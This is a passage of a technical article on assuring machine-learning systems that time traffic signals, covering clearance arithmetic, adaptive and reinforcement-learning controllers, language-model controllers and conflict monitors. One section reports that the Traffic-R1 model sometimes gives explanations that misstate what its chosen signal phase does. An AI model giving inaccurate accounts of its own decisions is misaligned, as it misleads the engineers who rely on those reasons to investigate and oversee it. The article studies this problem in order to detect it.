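# Assuring Machine Learning Systems That Control Traffic Signals and Road Infrastructure

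## How traffic signals work and where learned models enter

A traffic signal lets conflicting streams of road users take turns on the same piece of road. For most of the history of signals, an engineer either fixed the length of each turn in advance or wrote the rules a roadside computer used to adjust it. Cities and road agencies now also use learned models, whose behaviour comes from data or simulated experience rather than handwritten rules, to time signals, set motorway speed limits, detect crashes and forecast traffic. Assuring such a system means building confidence, justified by evidence, that it is acceptably safe for a stated use. At a junction, that work starts with the older equipment, because much of it stays in the cabinet and still switches the lights after a model is installed.

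### One car and one pedestrian

A car on a main street approaches a junction with a side street at 30 miles per hour (44 feet per second) and has a green light. A pedestrian wants to cross the main street, which is 60 feet from kerb to kerb, and presses the button. Their paths cross, so one of them has to wait. Engineers call a set of movements that receive green together a phase (in Britain, a stage). This junction has two phases, one for the main street and one for the side street and the pedestrian, who walks alongside the side street's traffic.

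The button is a detector, a device that registers vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians. For cars, the detector is usually a wire loop under the road surface. The button sends a request, or call, to the signal controller, the computer in the roadside cabinet that selects and times the lights. Before the controller can act on the call, the main street must receive its minimum green, the shortest green the controller will show. The US Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) 2008 *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a second edition, gives 7 to 15 seconds as typical for a main road at this speed. A shorter green can surprise drivers and lead to rear-end crashes.

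Next comes the clearance interval, the yellow and all-red time in which road users already committed to the junction can leave it. FHWA's handbook computes it from two terms:

yellow = t + v / 2a

red = (W + L) / v

Here t is the driver's reaction time (1 second), v the approach speed, a the braking rate (10 feet per second squared), W the width of the junction and L the length of a car (20 feet). At 30 miles per hour on level ground, with a junction 70 feet wide, the yellow lasts 3.2 seconds and the red 2.0. The yellow depends on stopping distance. At this speed a driver needs 141 feet to react and brake. Anyone farther back can stop, and anyone nearer will reach the line before the yellow ends. A car 100 feet away when the yellow appears crosses the line 2.3 seconds later and clears the far side at 4.3 seconds, nearly a second before the side street gets its green.

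The pedestrian signal first shows a white walking figure. *Pedestrian Control Features* (2026), the rules for crossings from California's road agency, Caltrans, recommends showing it for at least 7 seconds so that people have time to leave the kerb. A flashing hand follows, starting a clearance time that should be long enough for someone who stepped off at the last moment to finish crossing at 3.5 feet per second. For a 60-foot crossing that is 17 seconds, and a steady hand shows for at least the last two, before conflicting cars may move. The pedestrian therefore needs about 24 seconds in all. Where older or disabled people routinely cross, Caltrans advises engineers to consider 2.8 feet per second, which raises the total to 28. Two cars waiting on the side street might need only a few seconds of green, but the controller holds that green until the flashing hand ends, even past the phase's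 normal maximum.

A cycle is one complete sequence of phases. If the main street gets 41 seconds of green, the side street 19, and each change between them takes about 5, the cycle lasts 70 seconds. The pedestrian's 24 seconds fit because they continue through the side street's yellow and red. The split is the share of green that each approach receives, here about two thirds for the main street. The offset is the moment in the cycle when a signal's green begins, measured against a clock that neighbouring signals share. If the next junction is 660 feet away, a car at 30 miles per hour takes 15 seconds to get there, so setting that signal's offset 15 seconds later than the first lets the car arrive on green.

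Many controllers are also linked to a traffic management centre, the control room where operators watch the network and can override the signals. Boston's centre typically makes more than 1,000 real-time signal adjustments a month, according to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*.

### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive control

Under fixed-time control, which Americans call pre-timed, each green lasts the same time every cycle, whether or not anyone is waiting. According to FHWA's guidance on signalised junctions, most such signals hold several plans, with a different cycle, split and offset for different periods of the day. The method suits downtown grids where traffic is steady and junctions are close together. It needs no detectors, so detector faults don't affect it, but it cannot respond to an unexpected queue.

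Actuated control uses fixed rules to extend or skip greens based on the demand that detectors register. Each arriving car prolongs the green a little. The phase ends when no car arrives for a set time or when it reaches the maximum green, which for the main street here would be 40 to 60 seconds. The timer for that maximum starts only when someone on a conflicting movement is waiting. The maximum also limits the effect of a common fault. A failed detector normally sends a continuous call, as though a car were always there, so the phase runs to its maximum every cycle. Drivers on the other street wait longer, but they still get a green.

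Adaptive control continually recalculates signal timings from measured traffic. It predates its association with machine learning by decades. Britain's Transport Research Laboratory and its industrial partners built SCOOT, the Split Cycle Offset Optimisation Technique, and published the method in 1981. *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (Department for Transport, 1999), a leaflet for British road authorities, describes two earlier generations of traffic-responsive systems. The first picked plans from a library, and the second computed new ones. The leaflet reports that both changed plans so often that they disrupted traffic, and that neither performed as well as switching plans by time of day.

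SCOOT makes many small changes instead. Detectors at the upstream end of each road measure the traffic coming towards the junction, and a central computer predicts the delays and stops that slightly different timings would cause. Before each phase change, the computer may move that change by 1 to 4 seconds. Once per cycle, it may shift a junction's offset by 4 seconds. Every five minutes, or more often when demand is rising, it may change the cycle length for a whole group of junctions by 4, 8 or 16 seconds, aiming to keep the busiest junction at 90 percent of capacity.

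The New South Wales road authority developed SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, which its operators date to 1975. It divides the work differently. A regional computer uses detector data and a library of plans to set cycle, splits and offsets, while the controller at each junction extends, shortens or skips phases as cars and pedestrians arrive. If the connection fails, the junction keeps running on its own. SCATS now runs at more than 63,000 junctions. People wrote the rules of both systems by hand. Measured traffic changes the numbers that go into those rules but not the rules themselves, whereas a learned controller's decision rule is fitted to data.

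This history sets the baseline, the control method with which a learned signal system is compared. The Department for Transport estimated that SCOOT cut delay by about 12 percent against up-to-date fixed plans and by 20 percent against typical ones. In a 1993 demonstration in Toronto, the average reduction was 14 percent, and the reduction after a baseball game was 61 percent. The Department's leaflet was meant to encourage adoption, and the government was paying for SCOOT's development, so the figures may overstate its benefits. Even so, the gap between 12 and 20 percent shows how much the baseline matters. Fixed plans become about 3 percent less effective each year as traffic patterns change, so a new controller that beats a five-year-old plan by 15 percent may only have made up for the plan's age, and an engineer could perhaps have achieved the same gain by retiming the signals by hand.

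### What learned models do, and how much they control

Learned models have five main uses on the road network. They sense road users, typically by finding vehicles and pedestrians in camera images; choose signal timings; set speed limits, as a learned controller does on Interstate 24 in Tennessee; raise alarms about crashes and breakdowns; and forecast traffic for planners. Several of these tasks were automated before learned models were used. For example, SCOOT gained an incident detector in 1996 that compared live readings with historical ones.

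For safety, it is more useful to ask how much stands between the model's output and the road. At the lowest level of authority, the model advises an engineer. Google's Project Green Light works this way, and Boston is the best-documented case. In Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, the city's former Chief of Streets, describes how Green Light infers each signal's sequence from the anonymised movements of phones and then proposes a small change, such as moving 5 seconds from one phase to another. Green Light has no connection to the signal control system. An engineer reads the proposal on a dashboard and decides whether to make the change. A few weeks after a change, Green Light reports whether to keep it.

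Boston has applied Green Light's proposals at more than a quarter of its 900 signals, and delay at the altered junctions fell by 13 percent on average. The traffic-data firm INRIX, which evaluated the pilot's second phase with the City of Boston, found a 13.5 percent reduction, so the figure does not rest on Google's measurements alone. But the city reversed the changes at about a third of locations because they brought no improvement or made traffic worse, even though the proposals had passed an engineer's review. The review catches some errors, such as when Green Light has deduced the wrong phases at a complicated junction, but it seems to be a poor guide to how a plausible change will affect traffic. The city found the remaining problems by measuring traffic afterwards, which meant some weeks of worse timing.

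Engineers in other cities have also overruled Green Light's advice. According to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, Manchester's engineers often ignored it because they had deliberately set signals in many places to favour bus routes, and Seattle undid one change that brought no net benefit. The program is still spreading, and Vancouver began a pilot on 17 July 2026, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026).

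One level up, the system changes timing parameters itself, within limits. SCOOT is the long-standing example, though it is not a learned system. It adjusts splits, offsets and cycle lengths on live streets without operator approval. Its small steps limit how fast the timings move, but not how far. Ten successive 4-second steps in the same direction add up to 40 seconds, so the minimum and maximum green times must set the outer bounds. The limits are also settings, and version 3.1 of SCOOT allowed larger steps at long cycle times and during incidents.

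At the top level, the system chooses the next phase. The roadside controller at a SCATS junction does this by rule when it ends a green early or skips a phase that nobody has called. A learned controller at this level makes the decision instead, every few seconds, which is too often for an engineer to review each one. It is often trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, mostly in a simulator). That leaves the fixed equipment, including the conflict monitor, a separate device that puts the junction into flashing operation if it detects conflicting signals.

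The five jobs fall roughly as follows, from the least direct control to the most.

| Job | What the model produces | Who or what acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Expected traffic, for future plans | Planners and engineers |
| Incident alarms | A warning of a probable crash or breakdown | Operators in the traffic management centre |
| Speed limits | A limit from a permitted range | Roadside signs, then drivers |
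| Signal timings | Advice, new parameters or the next phase | An engineer or the signal controller, depending on the design |
| Sensing | A report that someone is there | The signal controller, at once |

Sensing belongs at the bottom of the table, even though a camera that counts pedestrians makes no control decisions, because an actuated controller acts on the camera's output immediately and without human review. A failed loop detector usually registers a car that is not there, which wastes green time. If a camera model misses a pedestrian at the kerb, the controller receives no call and does not show the walk signal.

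### What assurance asks for

Performance is how well a system does its job, which for signals usually means delay, stops or fuel. Boston's 13 percent is a performance figure and doesn't measure whether pedestrians had time to cross. A change that improves performance can also make crossing less safe. Franklin-Hodge gives the example of a longer cycle at a busy junction near a train station, which might help traffic but would keep pedestrians waiting, and they are the main users there. The longer people wait, the more of them cross against the signal, so the change could reduce safety even with every light working as programmed. To protect pedestrians, Boston requires at least 20 seconds for a 45-foot crossing, whatever the traffic volume. This matches the arithmetic above, with 7 seconds to step off and 13 to walk across at 3.5 feet per second.

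Security is protection against deliberate interference. A signal system could keep out every intruder and still be unsafe because its yellow light is too short. A system that is safe when its traffic data is genuine could become unsafe, or merely useless, if someone feeds it reports of nonexistent cars. Where such an attack is plausible, the safety case should include evidence about security, but that evidence cannot replace the rest of the case.

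The words "for a stated use" matter because the same equipment can be safe in one use and unsafe in another. The 3.2-second yellow is right for 30 miles per hour. If drivers actually approach at 45, those between about 210 and 285 feet from the line when the yellow appears can neither stop at the assumed braking rate nor reach the line before red, even though the equipment works perfectly. Learned systems also depend on the conditions of use, but those conditions are harder to identify because no formula lists them. Scientific American reports that Google chose Green Light's test junctions to avoid bus and bike lanes, trolley cars and heavily used pedestrian crossings, so good results there are weak evidence for a junction outside a station.

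Engineers can reasonably disagree about what is "acceptably safe". They disagree even about how long the all-red interval should last and whether a junction needs one. The interval takes green time from everyone, and a long-term study for Minnesota's transport department, cited by FHWA, found that crashes fell for about a year after its introduction but that the gain then disappeared. Such evidence can inform the choice of an acceptable risk, but a road agency still has to make that choice and answer for it.

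## How a learned controller chooses signal timings

Controllers that pick each phase themselves are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a computer tries out timings on simulated traffic, scores the results and adjusts the decision rule to raise the score. People write the scoring formula, which determines whose waiting counts. The formula is a sensible place to start checking such a system because an engineer can read it in a minute, whereas the trained neural network may contain tens of thousands of numbers with no individual meaning.

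### Reinforcement learning at one junction

The state is the information the controller receives before each decision. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, simulated a four-way junction where the state lists the number of vehicles in each approach lane and how long any current green phase has lasted. The action is what the controller chooses. In the simplest version, it either keeps the current phase or changes to the next. Kwesiga and colleagues offer eight actions, each a pair of compatible phases such as two opposing left turns, and a filter removes any pair that would cut short a minimum green or a clearance interval. The reward is the score the controller receives after acting. Kwesiga and colleagues use the negative sum of all vehicles' delays, with each delay divided by 300 seconds, so the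 best possible score is zero. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action.

Other designs leave the controller less freedom. The controller in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) keeps the phases in a fixed order and chooses only the length of each green, from 15 to 60 seconds. People waiting to cross then see the same sequence every cycle, which is easier to predict than an order the controller chooses freely.

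A good decision can look bad at first. Suppose a main street has a green light and one car arrives on it every 5 seconds, while six cars wait on a side street and no more are coming. The controller decides every 5 seconds, and its reward is minus the number of cars waiting. Changing phase takes 5 seconds of yellow and red, during which no cars move. After that, two cars can leave the side street in each 5-second step. The controller then changes back, and once the main street is green again, four cars can leave it per step.

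| Seconds | 0–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 | 25–30 | 30–35 | 35–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars waiting if the main street keeps green | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cars waiting if the side street gets a turn | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If only the next step counted, the main street would keep its green for ever, because six waiting cars are better than seven. Over 40 seconds, the totals are 48 for keeping and 29 for changing. Reinforcement learning takes the later steps into account by maximising the discounted return:

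G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + γ³ r_{t+3} + …

G_t is the return from decision t onwards. r_t is the reward that follows that decision, r_{t+1} is the reward after the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks each later reward a little more. Kwesiga and colleagues use 0.99, which makes the return in the example −46.4 for keeping and −28.4 for changing, so the controller learns to change. With γ at 0, the returns are −6 for keeping and −7 for changing, so the controller keeps the current signal and the side street never gets a green.

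γ also determines how much later consequences count. With γ = 0.99 and a decision every 5 seconds, a reward loses half its weight after 69 decisions, or nearly six minutes. With γ = 0.9, it takes about 33 seconds. A controller trained with γ = 0.9 would give little weight to a queue that reaches the previous junction two minutes later.

Kwesiga and colleagues train their policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses two neural networks: an actor that gives each action a probability, and a critic that estimates the expected return from each state. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training raises its probability, and a limit removes the incentive to shift that probability by more than about 20 percent in one update. Each training run covers an hour of traffic in SUMO, an open-source simulator that moves every vehicle individually. The team ran 5,000 of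 them, although scores levelled off by about run 500 for a model trained on one demand pattern and run 1,250 for a model trained on three.

Early in training, a controller's decisions are close to random, which is reason enough not to train it on a live street. Engineers usually freeze the policy after training, as Alsaqabi does, so it no longer changes in use. The policy learns nothing about conditions the simulator leaves out. For example, Kwesiga and colleagues simulate a junction with no pedestrians or right turns, where drivers follow SUMO's default settings. Policies can also perform worse outside the simulator they were trained in, and the benchmark *Sim2Signal* (2026) measures this decline.

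### Max pressure, and pressure as a reward

Much of this research builds on a handwritten rule called max pressure, whose theory Pravin Varaiya published in 2013. The pressure of a movement is the queue on the road the cars are leaving minus the queue on the road they are entering. The pressure of a phase is the sum of the pressures of the movements it serves. At each decision, the controller gives green to the phase with the highest pressure.

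Suppose 12 vehicles are waiting to go north-south and 9 are queuing on the road beyond, so the pressure is 3. East-west, 8 vehicles are waiting and 1 is queuing beyond, so the pressure is 7. East-west gets the green despite its shorter queue. Sending more cars north-south would mostly move them from one queue to the back of another, and they could block the junction if the road beyond filled up.

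The subtraction has a mathematical justification. One measure of congestion is the sum of the squares of all the queues. Moving one car north-south changes 12² + 9² = 225 into 11² + 10² = 221, a fall of 4. Moving one car east-west changes 8² + 1² = 65 into 7² + 2² = 53, a fall of 12. If cars leave at the same rate in both directions, the phase with the higher pressure reduces the sum faster. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) uses this idea to prove that max pressure can keep the average total queue from growing without limit for every demand strictly inside the range that some permissible way of running the signals could handle. Engineers call this property maximum stability.

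The property bounds the total queue over a long period but doesn't limit how long any one car waits. A lone car on a side street creates a pressure of only 1, so it can be stuck at a red light for as long as traffic keeps arriving on the main street. Basic max pressure also ignores pedestrians and assumes that roads have room for any queue, though later variants account for limited road space.

In simulation, max pressure beats fixed-time control when demand is unusual. *PointQ model of an arterial network* (2015) describes a test in which 270 extra vehicles an hour moved from a freeway to a parallel road. Max pressure cut their travel time from 650 to 475 seconds, though fixed-time control is easy to beat in such a test.

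*PressLight* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) sets the reward to minus the junction's total pressure. Earlier researchers had mostly picked rewards by intuition, and performance was very sensitive to the choice. In the example above, the total pressure is 3 + 7 = 10, so the reward is −10. Every car that crosses shortens the upstream queue by one and lengthens the downstream queue by one, which lowers the pressure by two. If three cars cross east-west and no others arrive, the total falls to 4 and the reward rises to −4.

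Because training maximises the discounted return, the policy can also learn to hold a green for cars that will arrive in a few seconds, provided that the state includes them. Max pressure uses only current queues, but it is proven to have maximum stability because it always serves the highest pressure. That proof doesn't cover PressLight, whose neural network is trained to lower pressure but may choose a different phase, so evidence about the network has to come from testing.

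The same research group extended learned control to whole networks with *CoLight* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which let neighbouring signals share information so that junctions could cooperate without offsets worked out in advance.

### Gains over other control methods in simulation

Most cities already have something better than a fixed plan, so learned controllers should be compared with actuated control. Kwesiga and colleagues compared a learned controller with actuated signals that had detectors on every movement and used the same minimum greens and clearance intervals. They used Synchro, a signal-timing program, to optimise the actuated signals' settings for the exact demand in the test. Over ten simulated two-hour runs, the learned controller's reductions in average delay ranged from 11 percent for eastbound through traffic to 32 percent for northbound through traffic.

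The range covers movements at one hypothetical junction, under a demand pattern used to train the controller. Under very different demand, a controller trained on that single pattern did worse than actuated control on some movements. The team also kept demand between 50 and 105 percent of capacity. Minimum greens determine most of the timing below 50 percent, while above 105 percent most phases run to their maximum and both methods end up close to fixed-time control. The gains therefore apply to moderately busy and busy periods and are little guide to performance on quiet nights or in gridlock.

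Alsaqabi reports larger gains at a simulated junction in Kuwait, using real traffic counts. Average delay fell by 46 percent against fixed-time control and by 34 percent against a controller labelled "actuated". That controller sets each green in proportion to the queue, from 15 seconds for no queue to 60 seconds for 50 or more vehicles, instead of extending it car by car. The 34 percent gain over this simpler rule would probably have been smaller against a properly tuned actuated signal.

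Max pressure is another demanding baseline. *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a PPO controller on four simulated networks. The table gives the average waiting time in seconds.

| Network | Fixed-time | Max pressure | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One four-way junction | 19.4 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| One junction from a map of Cologne | 9.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
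| Four junctions in a grid | 8.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Three junctions in Cologne | 6.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Reinforcement learning did better on two networks, equally well on one and worse on the one with the most irregular layout. Too little training may explain the worse result, since the team trained that policy for 30,000 steps and the single-junction policies for 100,000. Traffic was also light, with at most about 330 vehicles in half an hour.

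The ranking of the controllers also depended on the measure used. At the single Cologne junction, fixed-time control had by far the longest waits but completed the most trips, 438 vehicles an hour against 379 for max pressure. A road agency that used only one of these measures could pick either controller, depending on the measure.

### Language-model controllers

Since 2023, researchers have also used language models, neural networks trained on large amounts of text, to choose phases, because such models can handle situations that their signal training never covered and can produce a written reason. Traffic-R1 is one of the few that have been used on real streets. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, ACL 2026) reports that the model manages signals affecting more than 55,000 drivers a day, shortens average queues by more than 5 percent and halves operators' workload.

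Traffic-R1 is a small language model, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and its developers designed it to run on the kind of chips found in phones. The preprint *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the input as a short text that lists, for each of four phases, the queued vehicles and those approaching on three stretches of road. The output is a paragraph of reasoning followed by the chosen phase.

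Training had two stages. For the first, the team assembled 3,000 traffic situations. A model proposed a phase for each, a simulator checked the proposal, and two traffic experts accepted or corrected it. The dataset included the approved phase but no reasoning. During training, the model wrote several answers to each situation. An answer scored points if it matched the experts' phase and followed the required format. Training then made answers more likely if they scored above the average for that situation.

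In the second stage, the model controlled a simulated grid of 16 junctions with up to 8,000 vehicles an hour. The reward was based on queue lengths and waiting times, and the program divided it equally among all the decisions in a run, so helpful and harmful decisions received the same credit.

The deployment covers ten junctions in an unnamed Chinese city. Zou and colleagues compared Traffic-R1 with manual control by operators, switching between the two each week for six weeks and measuring on weekday evenings. The average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3, or 9.3 percent, and the longest queue fell by 4.4 percent.

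Traffic-R1 had limited autonomy in the deployment that produced these results. On ordinary days, a separate program forecasts the next day's traffic, Traffic-R1 drafts a signal plan from the forecast, and staff at the traffic authority review and approve the plan. The model makes live changes only during incidents, under expert supervision. The production figures support using Traffic-R1 as a planning assistant with human approval. They don't show how a model would perform if it switched phases unsupervised, or how Traffic-R1 compares with actuated or adaptive control.

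In simulations where the model chooses every phase, its lead over max pressure is modest. Zou and colleagues found average travel times 1.5 to 7 percent shorter across five traffic datasets from Jinan and Hangzhou. In *ProcessLight*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the published model on the same datasets and found reductions of 1.4 to 3.9 percent. Their own model, which uses a different training method, beat max pressure by 5 to 8 percent. The *OracleTSC* paper reports that this style of training is unstable and often brings only limited gains over the untrained model.

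Language models may have a clearer advantage in unusual events. Zou and colleagues collected 200 descriptions of incidents, such as a crash or a school bus loading children, and the responses traffic managers had chosen. Traffic-R1 picked a phase that matched the managers' response 85 percent of the time, far above the 25 percent expected from chance, but it still differed from them in about one incident in seven. Some designers use language models only for such events. In *ReasonLight* (2026), an ordinary reinforcement-learning controller handles routine traffic, and larger models adjust its choices for emergency vehicles and temporary traffic rules.

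### The stated reasons as evidence

Traffic-R1's explanations read well. In one sample, the stated reason for giving green to the east-west road is an approaching ambulance, even though 20 vehicles are queuing to the north. An engineer investigating a complaint would welcome such a record, but it is evidence about the decision only if the stated facts are true and influenced the choice.

Traffic-R1's training gives a correct phase the same score whether its explanation is true or false. In another published sample, students are waiting to cross, and the model chooses the phase coded NTST, which it describes as a "pedestrian crossing". The list of options given to the model defines NTST as a green for north-south through traffic. The choice may still be sensible, since pedestrians often walk alongside through traffic, but the explanation misstates what the phase does. Zou and colleagues acknowledge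 that restrictions on field trials kept them from studying at scale how often such errors make control unstable.

Zhao and colleagues test both whether the facts their model states are true and whether they influenced its choice. The model must reason in fixed steps that cover matters such as local queues, congestion downstream and fairness between phases. Each step contains claims that a program can check, for example that one queue is longer than another. If any claim contradicts the traffic data, the step scores −1. To measure a step's influence, the team deletes it and records how far the probabilities of the four phases shift. Encouragingly, the most influential steps generally concerned the factor that made the best phase better than the others.

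They also planted errors in reasoning for 100 traffic situations. Training that scored only the final choice would have rewarded false steps or penalised true ones for 22 percent of the steps. Their method made no such mistakes, although another language model supplied the correct labels. The method has only been tried on standard four-way junctions with a prescribed list of steps.

A controller can choose signal timings without explaining its choices. Zhang and colleagues tested two commercial models that return only a choice and a set of probabilities. On the single four-way junction, Jev, the better of the two, had an average wait of 3.7 seconds, compared with 6.0 for max pressure. On the three Cologne junctions, GPT-6 Luna Decisions had an average wait of 63 seconds, compared with 1.0 for max pressure.

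The more useful finding for an assessor is that Jev's average wait at the single junction rose from 3.7 to 297 seconds when the team listed queues lane by lane instead of grouping them by phase. Replaying recorded traffic with such changes to the input exposes a weakness that no explanation of an individual decision would reveal. An investigator can use a stated reason as a lead, but has to check it against the detector log and, ideally, replay the traffic with the stated fact removed.

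### Whose delay counts

Long waits lead people to cross against the signal, so the choice of the controller's objective is a safety decision even when every light meets its minimum times.

A reward that sounds sensible can still produce poor signal timings. Alsaqabi's reward adds points for vehicles that get through the junction and subtracts points for queues and waiting time. Alsaqabi retrained the controller with some of these terms removed. Average delay rose by 10 percent without the waiting term and by 18 percent without the queue term. With only the vehicle count left, average delay reached 77 seconds, compared with 49 under fixed-time control. This is probably because every controller served about 36,200 vehicles a day, so the count barely differed between good and bad timings.

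Delay has to be measured in some unit. Suppose both streets at a junction are waiting at red. The main street has 12 cars with one person in each. The side street has a bus carrying 30 people and a car carrying one, and 5 pedestrians are waiting to cross during the same green. Serving the main street takes 20 seconds, and serving the side street takes 24, the time the pedestrians need to cross.

| | Main street goes first | Side street goes first |
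|---|---|---|
| Who waits | The bus, 1 car and 5 pedestrians, for 20 seconds | 12 cars, for 24 seconds |
| Vehicle delay | 2 × 20 = 40 vehicle-seconds | 12 × 24 = 288 vehicle-seconds |
| Person delay | 36 × 20 = 720 person-seconds | 12 × 24 = 288 person-seconds |

A controller that minimises vehicle delay serves the main street first when more vehicles are waiting there, even if more people are waiting on the side street. Minimising person delay instead puts the side street first. Designers can build person delay into max pressure by weighting each movement by the number of people in its vehicles. *OCC-MP* (2024) does this, which favours buses and full cars.

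Minimising person delay does not by itself protect pedestrians. Without the bus, the side street has 6 people waiting, which makes 120 person-seconds against 288. The main street now goes first under both objectives, and at least 14 pedestrians would have to gather before person delay favoured them. The controller also needs a pedestrian count, which a push button does not provide because it sends the same call for one person as for 14. A controller that receives no pedestrian data in effect counts them as zero.

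The same arithmetic disadvantages drivers on quiet approaches. In one test, Kwesiga and colleagues found that waits at two left turns used by only 60 vehicles an hour were slightly longer under the learned controller than under actuated control. They attribute this to a reward that adds up delay over the whole junction, so a few cars hardly affect the total.

One remedy is to make long waits count for more, for instance by squaring each person's wait. Suppose one pedestrian has already waited 90 seconds and the side street is otherwise empty. Another 20 seconds adds 110² − 90² = 4,000 to the total, while stopping 12 newly arrived cars for 24 seconds adds 12 × 24² = 6,912. The controller would still favor the cars until the pedestrian had waited about 163 seconds, or longer if there were more cars. Squaring makes very long waits rarer but sets no upper limit on them.

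A maximum wait does set one, at a cost in average delay that a simple queue calculation can estimate. Let the main street carry 900 cars an hour in each direction, on two lanes that together can release one car a second. Each pedestrian crossing stops it for 29 seconds, 5 to clear the junction and 24 for the crossing. The total delay from one stop, in vehicle-seconds, is

D = qR² / 2(1 − q/s)

where q is the arrival rate (0.25 cars a second), R the length of the stop and s the release rate (1 car a second). D comes to about 140. Assume the worst case for drivers, in which someone presses the button as soon as each crossing ends. With a maximum wait of 120 seconds, there are 25 crossings an hour, and the average car loses 3.9 seconds. With a maximum of 60 seconds, there are about 43, and it loses 6.7.

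Halving the longest wait thus adds about 2.8 seconds to each driver's delay on average. That is a tenth of the 27-second delay in Alsaqabi's main result, close to the smallest gain that Kwesiga and colleagues report for reinforcement learning. Neither simulation includes pedestrians, so neither result includes this added delay.

A cap on green time does not by itself limit how long a road user can wait. Zhang and colleagues capped every green at 50 seconds, but a controller free to choose among four phases could obey that cap for hours while rotating three of them and never serving the fourth. Where Traffic-R1 is deployed, regulations require a pedestrian phase in the morning and evening peaks. The model has to plan around that phase, so pedestrians are served at those times regardless of the model's objective.

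## What the fixed safety layer guarantees and what it does not

A learned controller that chooses phases sends requests to the signal controller instead of switching the lamps itself. The signal controller applies its own time limits and sequence rules, and the conflict monitor separately checks which lamps light up. Many designers rely on this equipment to make a learned controller safe, and it does prevent some errors almost completely.

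### Permitted pairs and time limits

A typical US junction with four approaches has eight phases. Engineers arrange them in two sequences, called rings, with phases 1 to 4 in one and 5 to 8 in the other. One phase from each ring can be green at a time. By the usual numbering, 2 and 6 are the main street's through movements, 1 and 5 its left turns, 4 and 8 the side street's through movements, and 3 and 7 its left turns. A barrier separates the main street's phases from the side street's, and both rings have to cross it together. Phase 1 or 2 can therefore run with phase 5 or 6, and phase 3 or 4 with phase 7 or 8. This allows eight of the 28 possible pairs and excludes the other 20.

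The fixed layer can also enforce time limits. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026), a simulation study of bus priority, the learned controller requests a phase every 4 seconds. A request to change phase during the first 20 seconds of a green is discarded, so the learned controller has to repeat it later. When a change goes ahead, fixed software inserts 3 seconds of yellow, which the learned controller cannot skip.

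### What happens when conflicting greens appear

Suppose a fault in the cabinet lights the side street's green while the main street is still green.

1. The conflict monitor measures the voltage on each lamp circuit, so it registers the second green whatever the signal controller has commanded. It compares the lit circuits with a stored table of the combinations that engineers permit at this junction.
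2. If a forbidden pair stays lit for about half a second, the monitor trips. The delay keeps brief electrical noise from shutting junctions down.
3. Relays disconnect the lamps from the signal controller and connect them to a flasher. The US rules in *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* require this flasher to be independent.
4. Every approach gets a flashing red, which the Texas transport department prescribes for malfunctions in TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*. Drivers treat the junction as an all-way stop.
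5. The flashing continues until a technician fixes the problem. On restart, under FDOT's *Traffic Engineering Manual* (2018), the Florida rules, the main street goes to steady green and the side street to steady red.

From step 3 onwards, nothing the learned controller requests reaches the lamps. But the monitor can only shorten a dangerous state, not prevent it. A car at 45 miles per hour (66 feet per second) travels 33 feet in half a second. The change to flashing also comes without a yellow, because a monitor may start it at any time, as FDOT's *Chapter 3 Signals* confirms. A driver 150 feet from the line at that speed could not stop before it, because stopping takes 284 feet.

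The monitor also has to be set up correctly. Missouri's transport department has technicians use a *Conflict Monitor Harness Tester* to check that each lamp circuit reaches the right channel, because a monitor with crossed wires would compare the wrong lamps. The monitor cannot detect which way a lamp is pointing. The *Knowledge Base* (2021) of Jefferson County, Colorado, warns that crashes and strong winds occasionally turn signal heads towards the wrong traffic.

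### Clearance time on a faster road

Newer monitors usually check the yellow as well, but only against a general minimum of about 2.7 seconds. The right length depends on the road. At 45 miles per hour, with the same reaction time and braking rate as in the 30-mile-per-hour example,

yellow = 1 + 66 / (2 × 10) = 4.3 seconds

If the junction is 90 feet wide, a 20-foot car also needs

red = (90 + 20) / 66 = 1.7 seconds

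so the whole change takes 6.0 seconds. A driver 280 feet away when the yellow appears is 4 feet too close to stop at the assumed rate. The car reaches the line after 4.2 seconds and clears the far side after 5.9, just in time.

Research designs often use one fixed figure instead. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) gives every phase change 5 seconds of yellow and all-red, and states that clearing vehicles are therefore never exposed to newly conflicting movements. At the 90-foot junction, the same car would be 50 feet past the line when the side street got its green. Under these assumptions, 5 seconds is enough only at junctions up to 60 feet wide. At 60 feet, it is enough only for cars approaching at about 27 miles per hour, because slower cars take longer to cross and faster ones take longer to stop.

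Most of these shortfalls would be harmless, because drivers starting from rest need a second or two to reach the middle of the intersection. That delay gives no protection when a car reaches a new green without stopping. FHWA credits appropriately timed yellows with 8 to 14 percent fewer crashes and 36 to 50 percent less red-light running, but a monitor would pass a 3-second yellow on the 45-mile-per-hour road.

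### Masks, shields and penalties

Designers can also put a safety guard, a fixed rule that blocks or corrects unsafe outputs, around the policy itself. Action masking works before the policy chooses. A short handwritten program lists the forbidden actions and sets their probabilities to zero, so the policy can pick only from the rest. *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026) writes the mask for a minimum green as

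allowed actions = {current phase} if τ < g_min, otherwise all phases

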